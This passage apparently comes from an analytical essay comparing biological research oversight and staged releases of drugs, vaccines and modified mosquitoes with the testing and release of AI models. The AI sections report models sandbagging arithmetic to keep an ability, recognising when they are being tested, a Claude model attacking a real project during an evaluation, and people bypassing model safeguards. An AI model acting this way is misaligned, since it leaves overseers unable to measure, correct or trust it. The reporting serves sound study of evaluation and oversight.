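Drexler was describing his own field when he wrote about design-ahead in 1986, so the concept passes the first test in nanotechnology. In biology, mostly outsiders use the term "capability overhang". Scientists working on CRISPR and mRNA usually spoke of platforms or tools, although anyone who funds a vaccine platform before an outbreak is deliberately building up unused capability.

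The best example of overhang reasoning changing a decision is the early payment for vaccine production. Officials saw that manufacturing would be the next bottleneck after the trials and paid to remove it in advance. OpenAI cited overhang as a reason to move quickly, but it also had commercial reasons to do so and went on to buy enormous amounts of compute, so it is hard to tell whether the argument affected its decisions.

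Having doses ready when the trials ended almost certainly saved lives, and this is the clearest outcome in the record. Those doses were protective, and people wanted to release them as fast as possible. There is no comparable case in which a dangerous capability built up during a pause and caused a disaster when the pause ended. That is only mildly reassuring about AI, because no earlier pause held back a technology that so many rivals were ready to resume developing.

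## Can reviewers tell in advance which biological research is too dangerous?

American officials have spent two decades trying to judge how dangerous individual biological experiments are before anyone does them or publishes the results. They can name the kinds of experiment that deserve a closer look, but they have not found a rule that separates the few dangerous projects from the many harmless ones that resemble them.

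### Seven kinds of experiment

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, now usually called the Fink report. The anthrax letters were recent, and so was the Australian mousepox paper. The committee wanted experts to review any experiment that would do one of the following:

- make a vaccine ineffective
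- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
- help a pathogen spread
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape detection
- help someone turn an organism or toxin into a weapon

The committee asked for reviews rather than a ban. It expected universities' existing biosafety committees to review research first, and a new national board to advise on hard cases. The government created the board, known as NSABB, but took another eight years to issue a general rule requiring the reviews. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the later American policies back to this report.

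### Two influenza papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each submitted a paper on a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers usually use ferrets as a stand-in for people, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. NIH had paid for both projects, but the government's biosecurity advisers did not examine them until the teams had written up their results.

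That December, NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details. Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents doubted that many officials could use the information quickly and feared that others would misuse it. Officials looked for a way to give the details only to people who needed them, but could not set one up in time.

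In March 2012 NSABB reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. The board had some good reasons to change its mind, since Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. But one board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had planned the meeting to get that result. The same experts had reached opposite conclusions about largely the same experiments in about four months.

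### A list of fifteen agents

The first general rules came out in March 2012, during this dispute. Federal agencies had to look for projects that both used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven effects, most of them from the Fink report. In 2014 the government extended this duty to universities and other institutions that took federal money.

A list is easy to apply, because a biosafety officer can check the laboratory's freezers against it. But this one left out the SARS coronavirus, which had killed nearly 800 people less than a decade earlier, and it could not have included MERS, which doctors first identified a few months after the rules came out. It also left out mousepox, so the rules that followed from the Fink report would not have required a review of the mousepox experiment that had helped prompt the report.

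A team at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, and the work became public in 2017. Critics said it could help someone recreate smallpox. The American rules did not apply because horsepox was not on their list of agents, the laboratory was in Canada, and a private company funded the work.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been accidentally exposed to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but in October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

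The pause initially affected 21 projects. NIH later reconsidered and exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, so that they could go ahead. Some of the MERS researchers had been trying to develop a laboratory animal to test badly needed treatments.

### Trying to measure the risk

The government used the pause to find out how dangerous the research was, but published estimates differed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used the accident record of American high-containment laboratories, which showed about two infections for every 1,000 years of laboratory work. They assumed that between 5% and 60% of infections with a contagious new influenza would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in a given year. If the pandemic killed between 20 million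 and 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that this ignored the special precautions in Rotterdam, and put the yearly chance for that laboratory at less than one in a billion. At that rate, even the worst pandemic in the calculation would mean fewer than 1.4 expected deaths a year. The two probability estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were right, each laboratory's research would have had to save thousands of lives a year to be worth doing, whereas almost any medical benefit would have justified it if Fouchier was right.

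NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, about $1.1 million for a thorough study of roughly 1,000 pages, which it finished in 2016. Because there were no reliable figures for laboratory accidents, Gryphon mostly compared each modified virus with a natural one and estimated how much the modification would add to the risk. This avoided the dispute about absolute risk but did not settle it. A change that makes a pandemic ten times as likely matters a lot if the starting chance is one in 10,000 but hardly at all if it is one in a billion.

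Gryphon described the benefits mostly in words. For example, some experiments helped manufacturers grow vaccine viruses faster, and others helped scientists judge which animal viruses to watch. The study expressed the risks as expected deaths, so readers could not subtract one from the other and still had to weigh them by judgment.

Gillum and colleagues describe a continuing debate. Many virologists think that strict precautions make the research acceptable, while critics answer that no precaution fully allows for human error. Critics also suggest using less dangerous substitute viruses, but virologists reply that these often behave differently in the respects that matter, such as how well they infect people.

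Still, the study was useful. NSABB concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research was worrying enough to need extra oversight, and officials based the next policy on that conclusion.

### The framework that reviewed three projects

In December 2017 the government ended the pause. A committee at the US health department would then review a project before funding if scientists could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make them very ill. Work on vaccines and disease surveillance was largely exempt.

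By 2022 the committee had reviewed three projects, although NIH was funding tens of thousands at a time. Very few projects may have been dangerous enough, as NSABB's conclusion implied, but the committee also saw only what the funding agency chose to send. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, was passing NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. In a decision that became notorious, NIH staff did not send the project to the committee. They decided in 2018 that the framework did not cover the work, because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. As a precaution, they required EcoHealth to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

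NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report one result promptly, but EcoHealth disputed this. The viruses in that experiment were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic. The reviewers based their forecast on a lack of evidence, because nobody had shown whether the viruses could infect people. In 2023 Congress's auditors told the health department to define what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

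Even a completed experiment can be hard to classify. In 2022 researchers at Boston University made a hybrid of the original SARS-CoV-2 strain and the Omicron variant. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice it infected, while the original strain killed every mouse it infected and Omicron killed none. Reasonable people disagreed about whether the researchers had enhanced the virus, because the hybrid was much deadlier than Omicron but less deadly than the original strain.

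### The policy that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House published a longer policy, due to take effect a year later. NIH explained that it merged and replaced the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It covered many more pathogens than the old list of 15 and divided risky research into two categories. Institutions and funding agencies would handle the lower category. Under the U.S. Government's guidance, projects in the higher category, which covered possible pandemic pathogens, also needed a department-level review by experts.

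In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who would have to apply the policy. Over two days, most supported its aims, but they found key terms undefined and the text hard to follow. One participant said that colleagues "literally don't know how to apply this". They expected different universities to interpret the same sentence differently. They also worried that risky work would move elsewhere, since the policy applied only to institutions with federal funding.

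President Trump cancelled the policy on 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), his executive order required agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. The order also called for a strategy on privately funded research, which no earlier policy had covered. The replacement was due in early September 2025 but appeared more than ten months late, so the temporary suspension lasted far longer than planned.

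### The suspensions of 2025

NIH first stopped accepting new applications for such research. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) then told researchers to search their own projects for work that met the order's definition and to report it within 12 days, by 30 June, with no exceptions.

By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, found that at least 22 of them, about half, were for tuberculosis research. Most of these tuberculosis awards funded work on how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system. NIH had flagged 12 of the tuberculosis awards under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment.

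The group had an obvious interest in restoring the grants, but it also cited a *Washington Post* report that is harder to dismiss. According to the report, NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had judged safe. He also sent the White House a list of 172 more awards that might need suspending. The American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, arguing that the suspensions left the country more vulnerable to disease (ASM (2025)).

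An accident with drug-resistant tuberculosis could kill people, but it would be unlikely to start anything like an influenza pandemic, because tuberculosis spreads slowly, usually through long contact, and resistant strains are already common in much of the world. Treatment Action Group put the death toll from tuberculosis at 1.3 million in a single year, so any delay to new treatments also leads to more deaths.

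### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and published eight days later. Federal agencies can no longer fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

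- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules)
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

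This list includes nearly everything on the Fink committee's list, so the outcomes that cause concern have changed little in 22 years. The larger change is that the U.S. Government no longer starts from a list of pathogens. Any biological agent can qualify, and the definition of an agent includes any microbe that can harm a living organism or spoil food, which, read literally, includes bread mould. Almost all of the narrowing therefore comes from the phrase about societal consequences. The government's examples of these include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses for an important crop.

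A project that only *might* produce one of the outcomes can still receive money after an independent review. "Might" means that experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but very improbable. The review has several steps:

- The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could fall under the policy.
- If it could, a panel of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps with a first analysis of risks and benefits.
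- If an agency wants to fund the project, the researcher and the panel write a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the prohibited outcomes.
- A single national board, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. In an emergency, or for national security, it has 30 days or less.

If approved work unexpectedly starts to look dangerous, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators face the same main penalties as under the DNA screening policy, including up to five years without new federal life-science money. Grant recipients must also certify that they comply. The certification uses terms drawn from the federal law against defrauding the government, so a false statement could lead to a lawsuit as well as a lost grant.

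Institutions that take federal life-science money must also report risky projects that somebody else pays for. The government only encourages laboratories with no federal money to follow the rules, though it says it will explore further action on private research.

The White House policy restricts computer work much less than laboratory work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported that scientists may still use AI to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the design. The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to follow AI's effects on biology. Restricting design less than production is sensible as long as making an organism remains much harder than designing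 one, and as long as DNA suppliers check their orders.

### Too lax or too strict

Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said that ways of carrying out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Both are possible because much depends on how a review board interprets a few adjectives. A board could decide that hardly any project carries a "substantial" risk, or that any study of drug resistance does.

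Inconsistencies in the text add to the uncertainty. It allows projects that might be dangerous to proceed after review if they have a risk mitigation plan, but the definitions section says such a plan is not a way to allow dangerous *or potentially dangerous* research. The introduction describes research whose benefits cannot justify its risks, while a footnote says reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits. The deadline for agencies to write their guidance is 120 days in one place and 180 in another.

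Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told the same reporters that the policy seemed intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology favored funding safer laboratories and better training over prohibiting the work.

The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to allow, whatever their benefits. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research and argues that every scientist shares responsibility for preventing the most dangerous work. This is reasonable for experiments with a real chance of starting a pandemic, because the people who would die had no say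 in them. A grant committee of other virologists may also give those people too little weight. But the argument works only for the few projects that carry such a risk, and the 2025 suspensions show how easily officials can stop projects that don't.

Agencies have moved slowly since July. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects suspended until the national board exists and the agencies have issued their guidance. Counting from 20 July, the board was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects as paused, more than a year after the suspensions began. Meanwhile, NIH had released a separate draft policy on everyday laboratory safety. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the draft would cover all biological hazards, replace guidelines that are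 nearly 50 years old and remove some paperwork for low-risk research. The public had until 19 October to comment.

### Why the same mistakes recur

Dangerous projects are rare, which explains much of this history. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 projects are dangerous, and that a reviewer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer flags 9 dangerous projects and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 50 of the flagged projects is dangerous. With a stricter definition of danger, the reviewer might flag only 0.1% of the harmless projects, or about 10, but catch only half of the dangerous ones and let the other 5 go ahead.

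These numbers are invented, but American policy has moved between the two situations. The 2017 framework sent almost no research to review and may have missed something dangerous. The 2025 order stopped dozens of projects, including many that the agency's own experts thought were safe.

A second review helps greatly if the second reviewers judge independently. In the example, sending the 509 flagged projects to another reviewer of the same quality would leave about 8 dangerous projects and 25 harmless ones flagged. If the second reviewer trusts the first, all 509 stay flagged. The gain from independent review is a good argument for the national board in the 2026 policy, provided its members have the time and information to disagree with the first review.

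Independent review has been hard to arrange. Researchers want their grants, universities want the income, and funding agencies want to support good science. Gillum and colleagues cite evidence that senior scientists with high status often resist safety requirements, which makes it harder for a junior biosafety officer to insist on them. Under the 2026 policy, the applicant still makes the first judgment. The national board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless each year. The agencies that pay for the research also set up the board and decide whether to follow its advice.

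Reviewers can have an interest in stopping work, too. An official who has to carry out a president's order looks more diligent with a long list of suspensions than a short one. The reports about Memoli suggest this happened in 2025, and a rule against financial conflicts of interest would not have prevented it.

### Testing AI models

AI developers also want to know whether a system is dangerous before they release it, but they can examine the finished system, whereas a biology reviewer reads a proposal and tries to imagine the organism. An AI tester can give the same model thousands of tasks under varying conditions, and an outside organisation can repeat the tests.

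*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews tests of whether AI could help somebody misuse biology, and the results depend heavily on the task. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve beginners' success at laboratory tasks, although beginners who used them made somewhat more progress. But in a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In another test, which asked about laboratory problems, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

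A company could quote any one of these numbers to sound alarming or reassuring. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, and note that a good score on a written test does not mean that someone could complete a whole laboratory project. The slower studies also go out of date quickly. Few people now use the models tested in that randomised trial, so its result is a poor guide to today's models.

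Tests also cover only the system as the testers receive it. Users can make a model more capable by connecting it to other software or training it further. Chan and colleagues report that researchers trained Evo 2 on the kind of virus genomes its developers had left out, and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. Users may therefore achieve much more than testers did, even when the testers found no dangerous ability.

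AI models pose a further difficulty because, unlike viruses, they may behave differently when they are being assessed. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In 2024 Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that some models deliberately did badly at arithmetic when documents in the test indicated that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability.

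The usual statistics apply only if a model acts the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If it does, and it misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If it can detect the test, even a million clean trials may reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), after a Claude model attacked a real software project during one of its tests. When the institute replayed the situation with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they suspected a test. But telling the original model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less, so a mistaken belief that nothing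 was real is unlikely to explain all of its behaviour.

Strong AI models are also getting harder to test. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. To compare a model with people on a 27-hour task, testers have to pay each expert for more than three working days. Much valuable work also has no answer that a computer can check. AI testers began with much better measurements than biology reviewers have ever had, but they may end up relying on expert judgment for the abilities that matter most.

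### Many decisions and no measured outcome

Dual-use evaluation passes the first of the three tests of transfer. Biologists wrote the Fink report about their own field, and the government has used the idea under various names ever since.

Review has also changed decisions repeatedly. NSABB delayed two papers by several months, and officials stopped 21 projects in 2014 and more than 40 in 2025. But the decisions often didn't last. Both papers later appeared in full, and NIH exempted nearly half of the projects it had stopped in 2014. Each new policy also replaced an earlier one before anyone had measured the earlier policy's effects.

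Nobody has shown that any of these reviews prevented an outbreak or an attack. That doesn't prove they were useless, since a prevented pandemic would leave no trace. But the best-documented laboratory escapes involved natural pathogens. In 2003 and 2004, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught ordinary SARS at work, and the Beijing infections spread to other people and killed one of them. A review of gain-of-function proposals would have stopped none of these accidents. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, but if it did come from a laboratory, the reviews failed to prevent a pandemic.

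## When does releasing a technology in stages reveal its harms?

Reviewing an experiment before it starts means predicting its dangers. Staged deployment replaces some of that prediction with observation by exposing a few people or places to the technology first. In medicine, it has a good record of catching harms that are fairly common and appear quickly. It is much less effective at catching rare harms, and it can fail altogether for organisms that spread by themselves and for AI models that anyone can copy.

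### What each phase of a drug trial can detect

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must send its animal results and trial plan to the FDA, the drug regulator, which has 30 days to review them. The FDA can impose a *clinical hold*, an order that delays or stops a trial, if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. The typical figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*.

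| Phase | People | Length | What it can detect | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Tolerable doses and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Common side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, and less common or slower side effects | About 25–30% |
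| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Some of the harms that earlier phases missed | |

These figures imply that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3. Many of the others fail because they don't work, not because they are dangerous. But each phase can end a project.

Phase 1 trials are good at catching harms that are common and appear quickly. In London in 2006, doctors gave six healthy men an experimental antibody, TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. All six became critically ill, though all survived. The trial kept the drug from reaching anyone else, but the trial itself had no stages. The first symptoms appeared about an hour after the injections, so waiting a day after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five. European regulators have since advised researchers to leave a gap between dosing the first volunteers.

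### The rule of three

Rare harms are much harder to detect. If a harm affects each person with probability *p*, the chance of no cases in a trial of *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if none of *n* people suffers the harm, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for trials of more than 30 people.

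If none of the 3,000 people in a drug trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 person in 100,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in a trial of that size. If 10 million people later took the drug, the harm would affect about 100 of them.

The rule also covers only the harms that researchers looked for, and only while they were looking. A treatment for ageing, which people might take for decades, could do damage long after an ordinary trial had ended.

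### Harms that appeared after approval

In August 1998, the FDA approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, by which time confirmed cases had risen to 101, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*.

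*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) reports that the vaccine caused about one extra case of intussusception for every 10,000 infants who received it. The trials before approval had suggested this risk but were too small to demonstrate it, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines*. Between 18 and 56 of every 100,000 American infants develop intussusception in their first year without any vaccine, so a few cases in a trial could easily be due to chance.

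Merck therefore tested its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, on about 70,000 infants in 11 countries, half of whom received a placebo. Heyse and colleagues, most of whom worked for Merck, expected only about eight cases of intussusception among the first 60,000. A safety board compared the two groups as cases came in and could recommend stopping the trial if too many were among vaccinated infants. RotaTeq passed under rules that, in simulations, stopped a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk 85% to 91% of the time and a harmless one only 6% of the time.

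Even this trial was too small to reliably detect the risk. Studies in several countries later found about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants who received RotaTeq or its main competitor, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. At that rate, the 35,000 vaccinated infants in Merck's trial would have had at most about two extra cases. Health authorities kept using both vaccines because they prevent far more illness than they cause.

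Other vaccines have followed the same course. Early trials of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine found no major harm, but British regulators later received reports of a dangerous clotting disorder after about 15 of every million first doses (*Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID‐19 vaccination*). The FDA approved Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, in November 2023. It suspended the licence in August 2025, after reports of serious illness that included 21 hospitalisations and three deaths, one of which it attributed directly to the vaccine (FDA, 2025). The agency had lifted a pause on giving the vaccine to people aged 60 and over only 16 days before the suspension.

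Stopping a release can also cause harm. When the RotaShield vaccine left the market, rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, and for many of them the disease was far more dangerous than the vaccine. The next vaccines took years to arrive.

Releasing a technology in stages works when the harm shows at small scale, the stage can be undone, and somebody has the power to stop the release. Drug trials usually meet all three conditions for common harms, but they fail the first for rare ones. Doctors can still stop giving a vaccine as soon as a regulator suspends it, which protects future patients but doesn't heal those already harmed.

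### Modified organisms in the open

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) applies the same idea to genetically modified organisms. Developers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release "step by step", taking each new step only if the earlier ones indicate that it is safe. They must test an organism in the kinds of ecosystem it could affect before they sell it. But the directive recognises that organisms released even in small amounts may reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects. A small first release of such an organism may therefore not limit the damage.

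Oxitec, a British company, has tried staged releases of mosquitoes that mostly die out on their own. They are male *Aedes aegypti*, the species that spreads dengue, and they carry a gene that kills most of their offspring. Males don't bite. In the Cayman Islands, a small release in 2009 showed that the males could find mates in the wild. In 2010 the company and its partners released about 3.3 million over 23 weeks, and the local population fell by about 80% compared with an untreated area. In a later trial in a suburb of Juazeiro, Brazil, the number of adults caught in traps fell by about 95%.

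In 2019 Benjamin Evans and colleagues reported that after another Brazilian release, in the city of Jacobina, some local mosquitoes had picked up other genes from the laboratory strain because a few offspring of the released mosquitoes had survived and bred. Nobody showed that this made the local mosquitoes more dangerous, and the journal later warned readers that parts of the paper went beyond its data. But people could find this side effect only by checking after a release.

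In 2021 Oxitec began releasing mosquitoes in the Florida Keys from a newer strain in which only the daughters die. The next year it reported that every female with the gene had died before adulthood and that the gene had disappeared from the area within two to three months. This is strong evidence that stopping this kind of release is enough to undo it. The evidence on disease is weaker, because the trials mainly counted mosquitoes and were not designed to show whether fewer people caught dengue.

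### Why a gene drive has no small stage

Gene drives spread because nearly all offspring inherit them, and they are meant to persist. World Health Organization guidance describes testing modified mosquitoes in phases, starting with laboratory work, followed by confined trials, larger open releases and then long-term monitoring. Researchers have so far tested gene-drive mosquitoes only in laboratories and cages. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London used a gene drive to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 11 generations.

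The step from the cage to the field is so large because a gene drive that starts out rare can spread through most of a wild population within a dozen generations. Suppose one in 1,000 copies of a gene in a wild mosquito population carries a perfect drive, the drive does not weaken its carriers, and the mosquitoes mate at random. The share of copies without the drive is then squared in each generation. After ten generations, that share falls to 0.999^1024, or about 36%, so 64% of copies carry the drive. After 12 generations, about 98% do. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about one in 1,000.

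Making the first release of a gene drive 100 times smaller delays its spread by only about seven generations, which is less than a year for many mosquitoes. Real drives spread less smoothly, because carriers may be weaker and resistance can evolve. But if a drive works as intended, the size of the first release mainly determines *when* the whole connected population carries it.

Researchers can try to create a smaller stage by testing on a remote island, which would help as long as nobody carried the insects off it. They can also use a gene drive that spreads only once carriers make up a large share of the local population. A small release would then die out, and people could reverse a larger one by adding enough wild mosquitoes. But such a drive is much less useful against malaria, because people would have to release large numbers of mosquitoes in one area after another. A drive that reaches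 remote villages by itself costs less to use, but its ability to spread also makes it hard to test in one village.

### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a non-profit project that hopes to use gene drives against malaria, started with mosquitoes that had no drive. On 1 July 2019 it released sterile modified males in Bana, a village in western Burkina Faso. According to *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, the national authorities and the community had agreed to the release. The team later reported that the modified males survived less well and spread less far than unmodified ones. That was useful to know before a larger release, but releasing mosquitoes without a gene drive could not show what a drive would do to a wild population.

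Males of the project's next strain fathered almost only sons. Like the one before it, this strain had no gene drive. Target Malaria reports that two national agencies and an ethics committee approved a release in July 2025 and that the villages agreed to it. Researchers released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). A week later, the authorities ordered them to stop. On 22 August, the research ministry announced the end of the whole project, which had been running in Burkina Faso since 2012. APA News reported that officials had sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes and would destroy the remaining samples.

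The halt followed a disinformation campaign and a raid on the project's laboratories, according to Kupferschmidt, and the government cited a lack of public support. One week was far too short to measure the mosquitoes' effects, so the project lost its permission before anyone could tell whether the approach worked.

The villagers had consented to one release of mosquitoes without a gene drive. Most of the people a later gene drive would affect lived elsewhere, some in neighbouring countries, and nobody had asked them. Someone who objects to the final product also has a good reason to oppose its harmless first stage, because waiting until the last stage would be too late. Asking more people earlier might have helped, but they might still have refused. Somebody clearly had the power to stop the project.

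### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. It published a small version in February and larger ones over the following months. It released the full model in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had already published their own model of about the same size. OpenAI could have stopped at any step but had no way to take back the versions people had already downloaded.

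InfoQ (2026) reported that when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some Reddit users recalled GPT-2 and asked whether the caution was marketing. Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

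The first partners, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft, wanted to protect their software, so their work could reveal how capable the model was but very little about how criminals would misuse it. Anthropic planned to develop its safeguards on a less dangerous model first, which partly addressed this problem.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the company had first considered Mythos too dangerous to release. Much of the change seems to have come from Anthropic accepting cruder safeguards. On 2 June, it still lacked strong enough safeguards and said that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. A week later, it wrote that the new safeguards were deliberately too broad, so that it could release the model "both safely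 and quickly".

Programs that screen requests to Fable 5, the public version, pass anything they flag about hacking, and most questions about biology and chemistry, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. A small group of defenders received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards. Testers in an external programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around Fable 5's safeguards and did not find one, though the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one.

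### A recall after three days

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It lifted the order on 30 June, and the public version returned the next day with an additional safeguard.

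A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers, but users keep whatever they learned or made before the withdrawal. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 under the order, which did not cover the older Mythos Preview.

Anthropic objected that weaker public models could find the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* also complained that the order gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back, but its complaint about procedure is reasonable. The FDA lists its grounds for a clinical hold, so a drug company knows in advance what could stop a trial. For Fable 5, the government used export controls, which are designed to restrict who receives a product, not to judge whether it is safe. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through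 a clear and transparent process.

### Do AI harms show at small scale?

Suppose a company runs a pilot of 300,000 conversations and sees no serious harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 1,000 serious harms daily.

AI developers can run far more trials than vaccine makers, but the rule works only if the pilot resembles later use. Unlike a vaccine, a model can become more dangerous because people are trying to make it fail. An attacker can keep trying different requests until one gets past the model's safeguards, then share that request with thousands of others. A failure that was one in a million during the pilot could become common within days.

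Some harms also depend on how many people use a system. If a thousand people in a pilot use AI to write job applications, employers may barely notice. If nearly everyone does, employers may no longer be able to tell applicants apart, which the pilot could not have shown.

### Use inside the developer comes first

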